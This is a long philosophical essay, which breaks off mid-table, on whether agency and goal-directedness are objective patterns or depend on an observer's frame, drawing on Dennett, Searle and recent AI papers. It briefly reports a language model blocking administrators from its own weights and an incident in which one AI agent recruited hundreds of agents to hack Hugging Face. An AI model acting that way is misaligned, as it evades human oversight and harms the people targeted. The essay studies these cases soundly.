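# Are agency and goal-directedness natural abstractions or observer-relative patterns?

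## What is being asked when we ask whether agency is real

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as the capacity of a system to steer outcomes toward a goal, and researchers in biology, philosophy, cognitive science and artificial intelligence use similar definitions. An agent is a system that one can describe as choosing actions to bring about a goal. People describe colleagues, dogs, governments and lately software this way, and it mostly works, but they disagree about why. On one view, the world contains agents much as it contains zinc, and any sufficiently capable mind that studied the world would find them. On another, "agent" is a category like "vegetable", which suits creatures with particular needs and which a different creature might never create. Many positions fall between these two, and people who argue about them often turn out to be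 answering different questions.

### Four examples

When a stone falls down a hillside, nobody thinks it is trying to get anywhere, yet the goal of reaching the bottom fits everything it does. Abel and colleagues point out that one could equally credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Because a goal that perfectly fits a thing's behaviour is so easy to find, something more than fit must distinguish real pursuit of a goal from the stone's fall.

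A thermostat senses a room's temperature and switches a heater on or off. If someone opens a window, the heater runs longer, which looks a little like effort. Abel and colleagues also describe a broken thermostat, whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees. "Its goal is 20 degrees" describes the broken thermostat as well as it describes the working one.

The mouse example comes from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The mouse starts in the middle of a small maze, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability. It observes which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. The mouse's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. The rule may involve chance, as in "go toward the cheese with probability 0.8". A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. Assigning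 +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it is a hypothesis about what the mouse wants. Goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour aims at some outcome. A mouse that picks a side at random shows no goal-directedness toward the cheese, while one that heads for the cheese every time shows as much as such a simple maze allows.

The last example is an AI agent built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Someone asks the agent to book a flight. It searches, compares fares, fills in a form, gets an error message and tries again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, defines an agent by five operations organised around a task: perceiving, keeping track of state, deciding, acting, and adapting to feedback. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator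 asks what it was trying to do.

Published definitions differ on whether cases like these count as agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses a deliberately restrictive definition, which excludes a robot on a preset path because it does not generate its course of action at run time in pursuit of a goal. The survey likewise excludes fixed scripts that do not revise what they do as observations change. In an essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues include a much wider range of things, from bacteria to football teams. They treat agency as a matter of degree, with more in a human than in a fish and more in a fish than in a thermostat. They also compare agents on more than one dimension, so AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, ranks above humans for coherence but has far fewer options to choose among.

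Adaptation matters most on their account, meaning that the consequences of the behaviour drive the behaviour. They imagine a Mr Jones who waters his lawn because watering makes the grass green. If his grass needed no water, he would probably stop. Similarly, if the cheese were replaced with something inedible, the mouse should lose interest in that end of the maze, given time to learn. The stone, however, will roll downhill whatever lies at the bottom. The thermostat is a harder case. If somebody swapped the heater for a cooler, an ordinary thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room until the engineer noticed and rewired it. Perhaps the goal of a warm room belongs to the thermostat and its engineer together, or only to the engineer.

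### Three questions

Someone who asks whether agency is real may be asking whether "agent" is a natural category, whether a particular system in fact has a particular goal, or whether other minds would form the same category. Answering one of these questions settles less about the others than one might expect.

A natural kind is a category that reflects divisions in the world and not only the interests of those who classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives zinc as a clear example and contrasts it with "cars manufactured in Germany" and "culinary vegetables", which reflect human interests, though they are not arbitrary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses a cruder contrast, "footwear under $100". Knowing that a lump of metal is gold lets you infer a great deal else about it, far more than you can infer about a shoe from knowing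 that it costs $90.

Philosophers disagree about how demanding the standard for a natural kind should be. Some insist that one natural kind cannot shade gradually into another. An atom with 17 protons is chlorine and an atom with 18 is argon, with nothing in between. If agency diminishes gradually from humans to fish to thermostats, "agent" fails that test. A weaker standard requires only that membership support inferences about new cases, and "agent" has a fair chance of meeting it. The philosopher John Dupré holds that the world contains countless real divisions that cut across one another, and that our interests select among them. Botanists and ordinary speakers group lilies differently, for example, and Dupré considers both groupings legitimate. A claim that agency is or is not a natural kind is therefore not very informative unless it specifies which standard applies.

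Whether a given system has a given goal is a separate question from whether agents form a natural kind. "Car manufactured in Germany" is not a natural kind, but it is still a fact whether a particular car was made there. Similarly, "agent" could be a category of convenience even if it is a fact that a mouse is after a piece of cheese. And even if agents were a natural kind, like zinc, it might remain unsettled what a particular agent wants. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They also ask whether it would run after a replacement, and whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later.

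They conclude, partly for these reasons, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. But an experimenter could answer several of their questions by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal. Even so, each such experiment would leave still finer descriptions of the goal untested. Alongside the mouse, Rajcic and Søgaard consider a language model that blocks administrator access to its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Keeping people out might be the goal or a step toward finishing some job, and the model's behavior could look identical in both cases until the two goals called for different actions.

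Another question is whether an alien or an AI, learning about the world for its own purposes, would arrive at the category "agent". The answer wouldn't settle whether agents are a natural kind, nor would settling that tell us whether other minds would use the category. Every animal that eats may come to sort things into edible and inedible, even though edibility depends on the animal's gut. Zinc was a distinct element long before anyone grouped samples of it together, and a mind with no interest in chemistry might never group them. If Dupré is right, two minds could each recognize real divisions and share very few of them. The natural abstraction view claims that a wide range of learning systems would converge on "agent", and its mathematical version looks for summary variables called natural latents. The claim of convergence therefore needs its own evidence.

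### Ways of depending on an observer

Sceptics about agency often call it observer-relative, meaning that a thing has it only given some observer's interests, abilities or choices. The philosopher John Searle popularised the term. His *Social Ontology* (2006) contrasts observer-independent features of reality, such as force, mass and photosynthesis, with features that depend on us for their existence. However, features can depend on an observer to different degrees, and the weakest form of dependence does not threaten objectivity.

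The strongest form of observer-relativity is dependence on opinion. In *Searle vs Lawson*, Searle illustrates it with Rembrandt, whose birth in 1606 is a matter of fact, while whether he was the greatest painter who ever lived is a matter of opinion. If goals depended on opinion in this way, someone who insisted that a stone wants to reach the valley would not be mistaken. Even Rajcic and Søgaard do not go that far. They accept rival interpretations of a system's goals only if each yields successful predictions, and an interpretation can fail that test.

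Dependence on interests or abilities is more moderate. Cooks decide what the category "culinary vegetable" is for, and after that it is the tomato's properties that settle whether it qualifies. Agency might work like this if Daniel Dennett is right that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting it, since what is useful depends on who is predicting. A being that could follow every neuron in the mouse might have no use for the cheese hypothesis. (Dennett himself took the patterns that such predictions exploit to be real.)

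The mildest kind is dependence on a choice of description that anyone could make and check. For agents, these choices include where to draw a system's boundary and which variables to include, and together they make up a frame. The term comes from physics, where velocity is the textbook example of a quantity that depends on the frame. Suppose a ship passes a pier at a steady 5 metres per second, and a sailor drops a stone from the mast. The stone's horizontal velocity is zero measured from the ship and 5 metres per second measured from the pier. Neither figure depends on anyone's opinions or interests, and an observer in either place can work out the other's figure by adding or subtracting the ship's speed. If we ignore the wind, both observers will find that the stone lands at the foot of the mast and will get the same value for its acceleration.

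The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Space and Time* explains that frames in uniform motion relative to one another give different points of view on the same objective quantities of force, mass and acceleration. The question "What is the stone's velocity?" has an objective answer only once a frame is specified. Searle makes the general point that every statement comes from some perspective, and that this does not make what it states subjective.

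Nobody can say exactly where Mount Everest stops. Varzi (2001), in *Vagueness in Geography*, denies that this makes Everest a fuzzy object. He holds that many pieces of land, each with a precise boundary, could count as Everest, and that we have not settled which one the name refers to. Every sensible candidate includes the summit, so the summit's height is the same whichever one we pick, although the mountain's area varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) describes one treatment of such cases, which counts a statement as true if it holds under every admissible way of making the boundary precise.

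People seldom draw such lines on a whim. The logician Gottlob Frege remarked that the North Sea is no less objective because we chose which water to call by that name. Smith and Varzi, in *The Formal Ontology of Boundaries*, add that shipping, harbours and climate gave people reasons to mark off the North Sea, but that people had no comparable reasons to mark off a "Middle Sea" between the Bermudas, the Azores and Gotland.

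Agency depends on the frame we use, at least in a mild sense. MacDermott and colleagues note that if Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a model in which the only decision is whether to water, though he may have it relative to a model that includes his walks around the garden. Where we draw the boundary matters similarly for the AI agent. By the survey's definition, the whole loop of deciding, acting and responding to results is an agent, but a single call to the language model is not.

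It is less clear how far the comparison with velocity holds. Physics has a rule for converting measurements between frames, and some quantities are the same in every frame. It also has a reason to prefer inertial frames, in which a body free of forces moves uniformly in a straight line. Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency requires a frame, but they describe the choices that go into it as arbitrary and leave its mathematical definition to future work. If only an observer's purposes can favour one frame over another, dependence on a frame becomes dependence on interests again. But if most sensible frames give the same result for the mouse and differ only on the thermostat, agency looks more like Everest, which has vague boundaries but an easily identified summit.

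### What turns on it for AI

People who warn that an AI system will pursue a goal its makers did not intend, or will hide one, assume that there is a fact about what its goal is, and that this fact carries over to situations nobody has observed. Researchers disagree about this. Goal realists think a goal is something in the system that drives its behaviour, while goal reductionists think it is shorthand for many narrower tendencies. *Math for AI safety* illustrates why goals matter with a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. The paper also describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them that goal. The AI's own concepts also matter, because an instruction to respect people works only while the system has a concept of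 "person" that picks out roughly what its makers meant. The concept has a good chance of lasting as the system grows more capable and revises its picture of the world if it tracks something that any capable mind would find. But if it depends on human interests, or on human limits in predicting one another, a system without those may have no reason to keep it.

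## Dennett's view: agency as a real pattern seen from the intentional stance

Dennett takes something from both sides of the dispute. In *True Believers*, he calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but adds that people can discern it only by adopting a certain strategy for predicting behaviour, and can confirm it only by seeing how well that strategy predicts (Dennett, 1981). He writes about beliefs and desires more often than about agency, but the two are connected, because a system that acts on its desires in light of its beliefs is choosing actions to bring about a goal.

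### Three ways to predict what something will do

To predict a thing's behavior from the physical stance, you find out its makeup and the forces acting on it, then apply the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Physicists take it for granted that the method would always work in principle, but the calculations needed to predict a computer or a mouse this way are infeasible.

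The design stance saves most of that work. You ignore what the thing is made of and assume it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict at a glance when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Hearts and kidneys, which evolution designed, are predictable in the same way. But you can't predict from the clock's design what will happen if somebody pumps it full of liquid helium. Dennett had pointed out in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that we can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance.

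From the intentional stance, you predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. For the mouse in its maze, you first work out what it ought to believe. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit a system with every truth that its experience has made available and that bears on its interests. The mouse has seen the cheese on the left, so it believes that the cheese is there. It has also seen the colour of the walls, but nothing it wants depends on that. You then work out what it desires. For people, Dennett starts with survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, and adds whatever they believe to be a means to one of these. A shorter list is enough for a mouse. Finally, you predict that the mouse will go left, because a rational creature with those beliefs and desires would do so.

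Dennett holds that false beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. A man may believe something false because a clever friend with no motive to deceive him told him so, and most of the beliefs in that explanation are true. Dennett also starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the case requires.

Predictions from the intentional stance are usually coarse. A chess player often has dozens of legal moves, and we may only be able to narrow them to the perhaps half a dozen worth considering. We can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but we may be able to predict that he will side with the unions against his party. Dennett considers ignoring such detail a strength because it lets us make long chains of predictions. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid KGB agent, anyone could predict the cabinet meeting, his suspension,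 the news conference, the editorials and the letters responding to them, though no physicist or biologist could calculate these events.

We can apply the intentional stance to anything. Dennett's example is the lectern he was speaking from. We could predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett rules the lectern out because we already knew it would do nothing and picked the beliefs and desires to match. The rock whose goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock fails for the same reason. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance often gives us predictions that we have no other practical way to get.

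### A test for whether a pattern is real

Prediction can succeed only if there is some regularity to exploit, and in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say when such a regularity is really there. He began with six small black-and-white images, A to F, of a pattern he called "bar code", a row of five black squares with white gaps between them. A program printed each image as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, and added random noise. In the reprint in Bedau and Humphreys's *Emergence* (2008), the noise ranges from 1 per cent in image D to 50 per cent in image F. The squares are almost perfect in D but impossible to see in F, where each dot is as likely to be wrong as right.

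The same program produced all six images, but Dennett doesn't think this means the squares are still there in F. He thinks a pattern must be something that could in principle be recognised, and he offers a test that doesn't depend on anybody's eyesight. He borrows a definition from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, on which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. A series therefore has a pattern if a shorter description exists. Sending any of the images dot by dot takes 900 bits, but you could send D as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 ..." and use far fewer.

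The arithmetic is worth doing, because a plain list of exceptions is less efficient than Dennett suggests. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits. D has about nine wrong dots, so its list costs about 90 bits. A has about 225, and listing them would take some 2,250 bits, far more than the image itself. A better code takes advantage of the fact that wrong dots are rarer than right ones. If a fraction *p* of the dots is wrong, the lowest average cost of recording which ones they are is

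900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits,

plus a short description of the squares themselves.

| Image | Noise | Bits to record the wrong dots | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 0 |

The bar code pattern passes easily in D and B and fails in F. E is a close call because the description of the squares has to fit within the 77 bits saved, and its length depends on the language used. Dennett rules out naming the images and sending only a name, since a system with a name for every possible 900-dot image would need names 900 bits long. On a longer strip of the same pattern, the saving would grow while the description of the squares stayed the same length, so the choice of language matters only for small or faint patterns.

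For Dennett, a pattern is real if a shorter description of the data exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If you convert image B into hexadecimal digits, four dots to a digit, a human reader will find it very hard to tell from a random string, because the groups of four don't line up with the image's runs of ten. Expert chess players take in a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse with randomly placed pieces, while novices find both equally hard to remember. On this account, the patterns exist even though observers differ greatly in which ones they can detect.

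### A chess player made of dots

Dennett moves from bar code to agents using the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every tick of the clock, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid, tick by tick, without error.

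People who watch the grid soon start talking about objects made of many cells. A glider is a group of five cells that reappears after four ticks a little to the southeast. An eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Strictly speaking, nothing moves, since cells only switch on and off. But someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict roughly what a big arrangement will do without computing each cell, though stray debris may spoil the prediction.

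In principle, one can build a universal computer out of such parts, and so a program that plays chess against itself. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, it would fill a screen 3 kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a haze. Someone who guessed that the haze was playing chess, and who worked out which arrangements of cells stood for which moves, could predict it by asking what White's best move was, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. This prediction might fail, because the program might play badly or debris might break it, but it would take enormously less effort. Dennett thinks we avoid just as much effort when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him.

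### Two observers who both get rich

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple bar code pattern and accepts that he will be wrong about a third of the dots, as in image E. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown tells Jones that the simpler pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that if it were an illusion, he would be broke. At even odds and a dollar a bet, Jones makes about 34 cents per bet and Brown makes 90. If Brown needs three times as long to work out each bet, Jones earns slightly more in the same amount of time.

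Brown might still say that his pattern contains Jones's and improves on it. Neither man can say this about their interpretations of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but they have smoothed over the irregularities in her behaviour differently. So they sometimes bet differently on whether she will order steak or lobster or, in the worst case, whether she will kill herself. Each wins some of these bets, with no regularity that either could use to improve his account. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the rivalry look too harmless, because people never bet differently as a result of using different temperature scales.

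For Dennett, an interpretation can be right only about the pattern in what Ella does and is disposed to do. If both accounts are compact and reliable over the long run, there is no hidden fact about which one is right. A close look at her brain in the last seconds would favour one of them on that occasion, but that means leaving the intentional stance for a lower one, and both men had agreed to treat such details as noise. Interpretations can still be plain wrong. An account becomes less plausible if it has to say that Ella took the bullets for chocolates in foil, and then has to explain why she did. In 1981 Dennett also expected ties between radically different interpretations to be practically negligible for human beings, much as a long enough coded message seldom has two unrelated solutions.

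This argument depends on there being no further fact in Ella's head that settles what she believes. Jerry Fodor thought there was such a fact, because he held that beliefs are sentences in a "language of thought" that the brain stores and manipulates. If he was right, examining Ella's brain could in principle show what she believed and break the tie. Dennett doesn't rule this out. In 1981 he thought some version of the idea would probably prove correct, since he could think of no other way for a finite brain to keep learning new things without being overwhelmed. But he denied that the success of the intentional stance proves it. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and evolution could similarly have produced creatures that behave reasonably without storing their reasons as sentences. His claim that there may be no further fact about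 Ella is therefore conditional, and neuroscience could overturn it.

### Why he still calls it realism

Dennett places himself in the middle of five positions on how real beliefs are. Fodor's realism is the strongest, and Davidson's is a little stronger than Dennett's. On the other side, Richard Rorty holds that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder, and Paul Churchland denies that beliefs exist and expects neuroscience to replace them with something better.

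Dennett answers Rorty by pointing to how well different descriptions have worked in practice. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart shows where the rocks are. Astrology also offers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. Dennett grants Churchland that a description at the level of neurons would predict some of what we dismiss as noise in everyday psychology. But it might take so much effort that nobody would use it, just as nobody stops talking about tables and chairs and describes them in terms of particle physics instead.

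Dennett compares beliefs and desires to centres of gravity, his favourite example. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a lump of matter. So is his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. He regards the lost sock centre as a joke, but thinks centres of gravity are real in the sense that matters to science, because they help us represent real forces. He thinks beliefs and desires are real in the same sense. *Real Patterns* leaves it to others to decide whether this view is realism, though *True Believers* had already called it a milder sort of realism. *True Believers* also says that in some cases there is no fact about what a person believes, but that when and why this happens is an objective matter.

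### Martians who need no psychology

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. They predict all our movements by physics alone and never think of us as wanting anything. If having goals just means being best predicted from the intentional stance, then we have goals relative to one another but not relative to the Martians, and our goals start to look like a by-product of human limitations.

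Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move on the dial. They would still miss the pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett also compares a human's prediction with a Martian's. Mrs Gardner tells her husband on the telephone to bring his boss to dinner, buy some wine and drive carefully. A human who overhears this predicts that a car will deliver two people and a bottle within an hour. A Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every junction and near-collision along the way, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

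This argument works well against Martians who calculate only what actually happens. More thorough Martians could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his other hand, sent a note, or done any number of other things. They would then have every fact that makes up the pattern and would lack only a short way of stating it, which they don't need. So Dennett has shown that the pattern is there for the Martians to find, but not that they would look for it. He adds that beings who observe, predict and communicate must see themselves as having beliefs and desires, so the Martians already have the concept even if they don't apply it to us. That is plausible for Martians who have to deal with one another, but less obvious for a solitary one.

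### Lawns, thermostats and animals that look for food

Searle thinks Dennett fails to distinguish wanting something from behaving as if one wanted it. It can be useful to call a dry lawn thirsty, but nobody supposes that the grass wants water as a thirsty person does. The person's desire exists whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe her that way. If a useful description were enough to give something a mind, Searle argues, water running downhill would have one, since it behaves as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom.

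Dennett is not troubled by such cases. He reports that an electrician protected his water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best path to the ground but sometimes falls for the second best. He says that sorting the real believers from the rest would be an endless task unless somebody simply laid down the answer. A thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold is very thin, because the same device could just as well control the water level in a tank. Suppose it also had eyes that recognised shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. Fewer other interpretations would fit with each addition, but there would be no point at which a real belief replaced a fake one. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) denies that anything, human beings included, is a real case rather than an "as if" one. He says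 there are only better and worse approximations to an ideal, as with frictionless bearings.

The lack of a sharp line doesn't make the two ends of the range alike, however. Searle could accept every step in making the thermostat more complex and still ask whether it ever wants anything in the way he does. Dennett has no answer that would satisfy him, because Searle is asking about more than behaviour. Searle's objection has less force if the question is whether a system chooses its actions to bring about a goal, since it isn't obvious that doing so requires feeling anything.

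The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who counts himself an ally of Dennett's, would like to exclude thermostats from agency without appealing to inner feeling. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its goals, given that chemistry offers a deeper and more exact explanation. He answers that goals can unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That rule covers everything it does, so there is no reason to mention wanting. Another animal gets its food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These episodes share only that the animal's surroundings resembled ones in which it could get food, and that it did something likely to get it. Saying "it wants food" captures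 what they share. A thermostat is like the sea creature, because "it closes the switch below 65 degrees" covers everything it does. Bennett would also drop the word "stance", which he thinks makes Dennett sound less of a realist than he is.

Dennett replies that one theorist's unifying concept is another's shorthand for a list of tropisms, which are fixed responses to particular stimuli. Any finite record of behaviour can be described as such a list, but Dennett's own test gives a reason to side with Bennett. The thermostat's rule is already about as short as any statement of its goal, so stating the goal doesn't shorten the description. For the animal, "it wants food" is much shorter than the list. Unlike the list, it also implies that the animal will go after food in ways not yet recorded, though only experiments can settle whether it does.

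### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects to Dennett's assumption of rationality. A boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change. If the boy were fully rational, he would have to believe that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or else be a cheat. But everybody assumes he isn't yet good at sums. An astronaut may also send his craft into a spin because he forgot about an asteroid he could see through the window. We explain people's behavior by such mistakes all the time, and Stich argues that these explanations make no sense if only ideally rational systems have beliefs and desires.

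Dennett also doesn't think evolution guarantees that creatures will be rational, or even mostly right. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to avoid everything that looks similar. It may end up with many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but these do it little harm where other food is plentiful.

Dennett's instruction to revise rationality downward partly answers Stich's objection. With enough revisions, one could fit any goal to any behaviour, but the compression test limits this because every excuse makes the description longer. "He is bad at sums" is a short amendment, and it predicts that the boy will make more mistakes with harder sums and will sometimes hand over too much. If he only ever errs in his own favour, cheating becomes the better hypothesis. Read this way, Dennett's view can accommodate Stich's examples, but it then depends on whether a goal, together with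 a few stated limitations, gives a compact and accurate account of what the system does, rather than on perfect rationality.

### What the stance leaves unexplained

Some AI safety researchers object, more practically, that the intentional stance doesn't reduce agency to anything simpler. To use it, you need some idea of which goals are likely. We have one for people and animals, and Dennett's list of basic desires is meant for creatures that evolved. Nobody has such a list for a neural network with a trillion parameters, and we need a theory of agency partly to learn whether our ideas about human goals carry over to it. These critics would prefer to define agency by a system's internal processes, such as whether it considers a range of plans, compares their consequences and sticks to the one it judges best.

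Dennett could accept most of this. He distinguishes knowing that the stance works from knowing what machinery makes it work, and says that for human beings we know only the easy part of the latter, that evolution made us roughly rational. The complaint shows that someone who agreed with him completely would still be badly placed to predict an unfamiliar machine, not that he is wrong about what agents are. Even so, defining agency by its machinery has a drawback, since two systems that behaved identically in every situation could then differ in whether they were agents.

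### Two claims that may not fit together

Others in the same field have adopted Dennett's view to explain what it would mean for an AI system to be an agent. On their reading, no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models the system for a given observer. They conclude that we should ask how much sense it makes, given what we know, to treat an AI as an agent, instead of asking whether it "really is" one. They apply this view to themselves too, saying that a person's sense of being an agent comes from one part of the mind modelling the rest.

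The two claims are compatible, just as the matching claims about velocity are. "Observer" can mean a predictor with certain data and a certain amount of computing power, defined without mentioning beliefs or desires. This avoids a regress in which an observer who adopts a stance already seems to be an agent, and so seems to need an observer of its own.

The first claim is stronger than anything Dennett says, though. In *True Believers* he wants to discourage the idea that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He writes that adopting the stance is a free decision, but that the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". By the test in *Real Patterns*, a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, and that doesn't depend on who is looking. If "agent" means "a system whose behaviour has a short description in terms of goals", then whether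 the mouse is an agent is an observer-independent fact, and it is the same for the Martians. The first claim holds only if "agent" means "a system that this observer predicts best by assuming goals", and then it is trivially true because the definition already mentions an observer.

Dennett's version leaves gaps. A description in terms of goals must do better than other short descriptions, not just be shorter than the raw data, because a crystal's structure is also highly compressible and a crystal has no goals. Jones and Brown could not agree on how to weigh brevity against accuracy when comparing descriptions. Seeing chess in the Game of Life also requires a scheme that says which arrangements of cells stand for which moves, and with a complicated enough scheme one could find a game of chess in almost anything. Millhouse (2021) proposes to count a pattern as well instantiated only if a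 short program can carry out the interpretation, which he thinks makes the view more firmly realist while keeping its flexibility. Other researchers have tried to turn the stance itself into a calculation. Even if they succeed, somebody will have to decide how much better a goal must predict than its rivals before the system counts as an agent. That choice determines whether the thermostat is an agent, though it hardly matters for the mouse, which would pass any reasonable threshold.

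## The view that agency always depends on a chosen frame

On Dennett's view, the observer decides how much better a goal-based explanation must predict behavior than its rivals do. Abel and colleagues think the observer has to decide much more. They study reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They claim that any measurement of agency requires a frame, and that the choices that make up a frame are arbitrary.

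Perhaps nobody can call a thing an agent without first making some choices, but the further claim that any choice is as good as another needs separate support.

### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and colleagues take most of their definition from *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009). Under this definition, a system is an agent only if it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in light of that goal. Barandiaran and colleagues treat the last two conditions as one. Abel and colleagues argue that applying each of the four conditions requires a prior decision, and a frame is the set of these decisions.

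To illustrate the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. If she is using it to feel her way across a dark room, she learns about the floor at the tip of the stick, so it makes sense to count the stick as part of her, but not if she is carrying it home for firewood. The same problem arises in software when a program uses a random-number generator to pick its moves. If the generator is inside the boundary, the program's policy is "go left half the time". If it is outside, its output is something the program observes, and the policy becomes "go left on even numbers", which is deterministic.

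Abel and colleagues admit that the boundary may be a special case, since choosing a boundary means choosing which system to ask about. It is also the least worrying case, because nobody thinks weight depends on the observer just because a woman with a stick weighs more than the woman alone.

Barandiaran and colleagues also require an agent to be the source of what it does, as a bird is when it flaps its wings but a wall isn't when a wrecking ball knocks it over. Their test is whether the system changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other, as a diver does when she jumps off a cliff into the sea. They don't require the system to supply the energy for its actions, because cases like a gliding bird, which gets most of its energy from the wind, are harder to classify. They also don't rely on statistical measures of influence, since a person diving and a person falling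 look much the same for most of the way down.

Abel and colleagues say that even with that test settled, the answer depends on which variables we include in our model of what causes what, as it did for Mr Jones and his broken sprinkler. Kenton and colleagues, who devised a method for finding agents in causal models, acknowledge that its results depend on this choice.

Whether a system adapts depends on what we count as a change. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A working thermostat's output changes with its input, but its rule stays the same. Someone who counts only changes of rule will say that the thermostat doesn't adapt, but might say that a mouse does when it stops going left after a week of finding nothing there. Yet we could also describe the mouse with one longer rule that takes its whole history as input, and that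 rule stays the same throughout.

### Goals that fit any behaviour

The remaining condition, having a goal, causes the most trouble. The broken thermostat and the rock have already shown how easily one can find a goal that fits, and a result from inverse reinforcement learning makes the point general. Researchers in that field watch a system's behaviour and try to infer its reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Suppose every number is zero. Then every policy earns the same total, no policy could earn more, and so every policy is optimal. A mouse that runs to the cheese, a mouse that picks sides at random and a mouse that never moves are all doing as well as possible by this standard. (Less trivial constructions also allow one to credit any behaviour with maximising some utility function.)

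Abel and colleagues conclude that an observer needs a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, and that this principle is part of the frame. But the zero function is easy to rule out without appealing to anyone's interests. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) that modelling something as an agent with a constant utility function makes no false predictions, but no substantive ones either. They call an agent non-trivial only if its policy would change if the rest of the system worked differently in some way. A mouse that would stop running to the left if the cheese there were inedible passes this test, but the broken thermostat fails because its output would be the same whatever happened elsewhere in the house.

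Ruling out empty goals still leaves many others. Abel and colleagues mention Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, as one principle researchers have tried for choosing among them, but the work they cite for it is a proof that it isn't enough.

### Telling a goal from a mistake

People often fail to get what they want, so anyone who infers goals from behaviour also has to work out how the person makes choices, mistakes included. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner *p* as a procedure that turns a reward function *R* into a policy π. An explanation of someone's behaviour is then a pair (*p*, *R*) such that *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching longer would reveal nothing new. Even then, for any policy and any reward function,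 some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

For example, suppose a bell sometimes rings while the mouse is in its maze. The mouse goes to whichever side has the cheese unless the bell rings, in which case it goes left regardless of where the cheese is. At least four explanations fit this policy exactly.

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheese: +1 for getting it, −1 for missing it | Takes the best action, except that a bell startles it into going left |
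| Nothing: 0 for every outcome | Follows a habit of going to the cheese side when it is quiet and left when a bell rings |
| To do exactly what it does: +1 for each action in its policy, 0 for any other | Always takes the best action |
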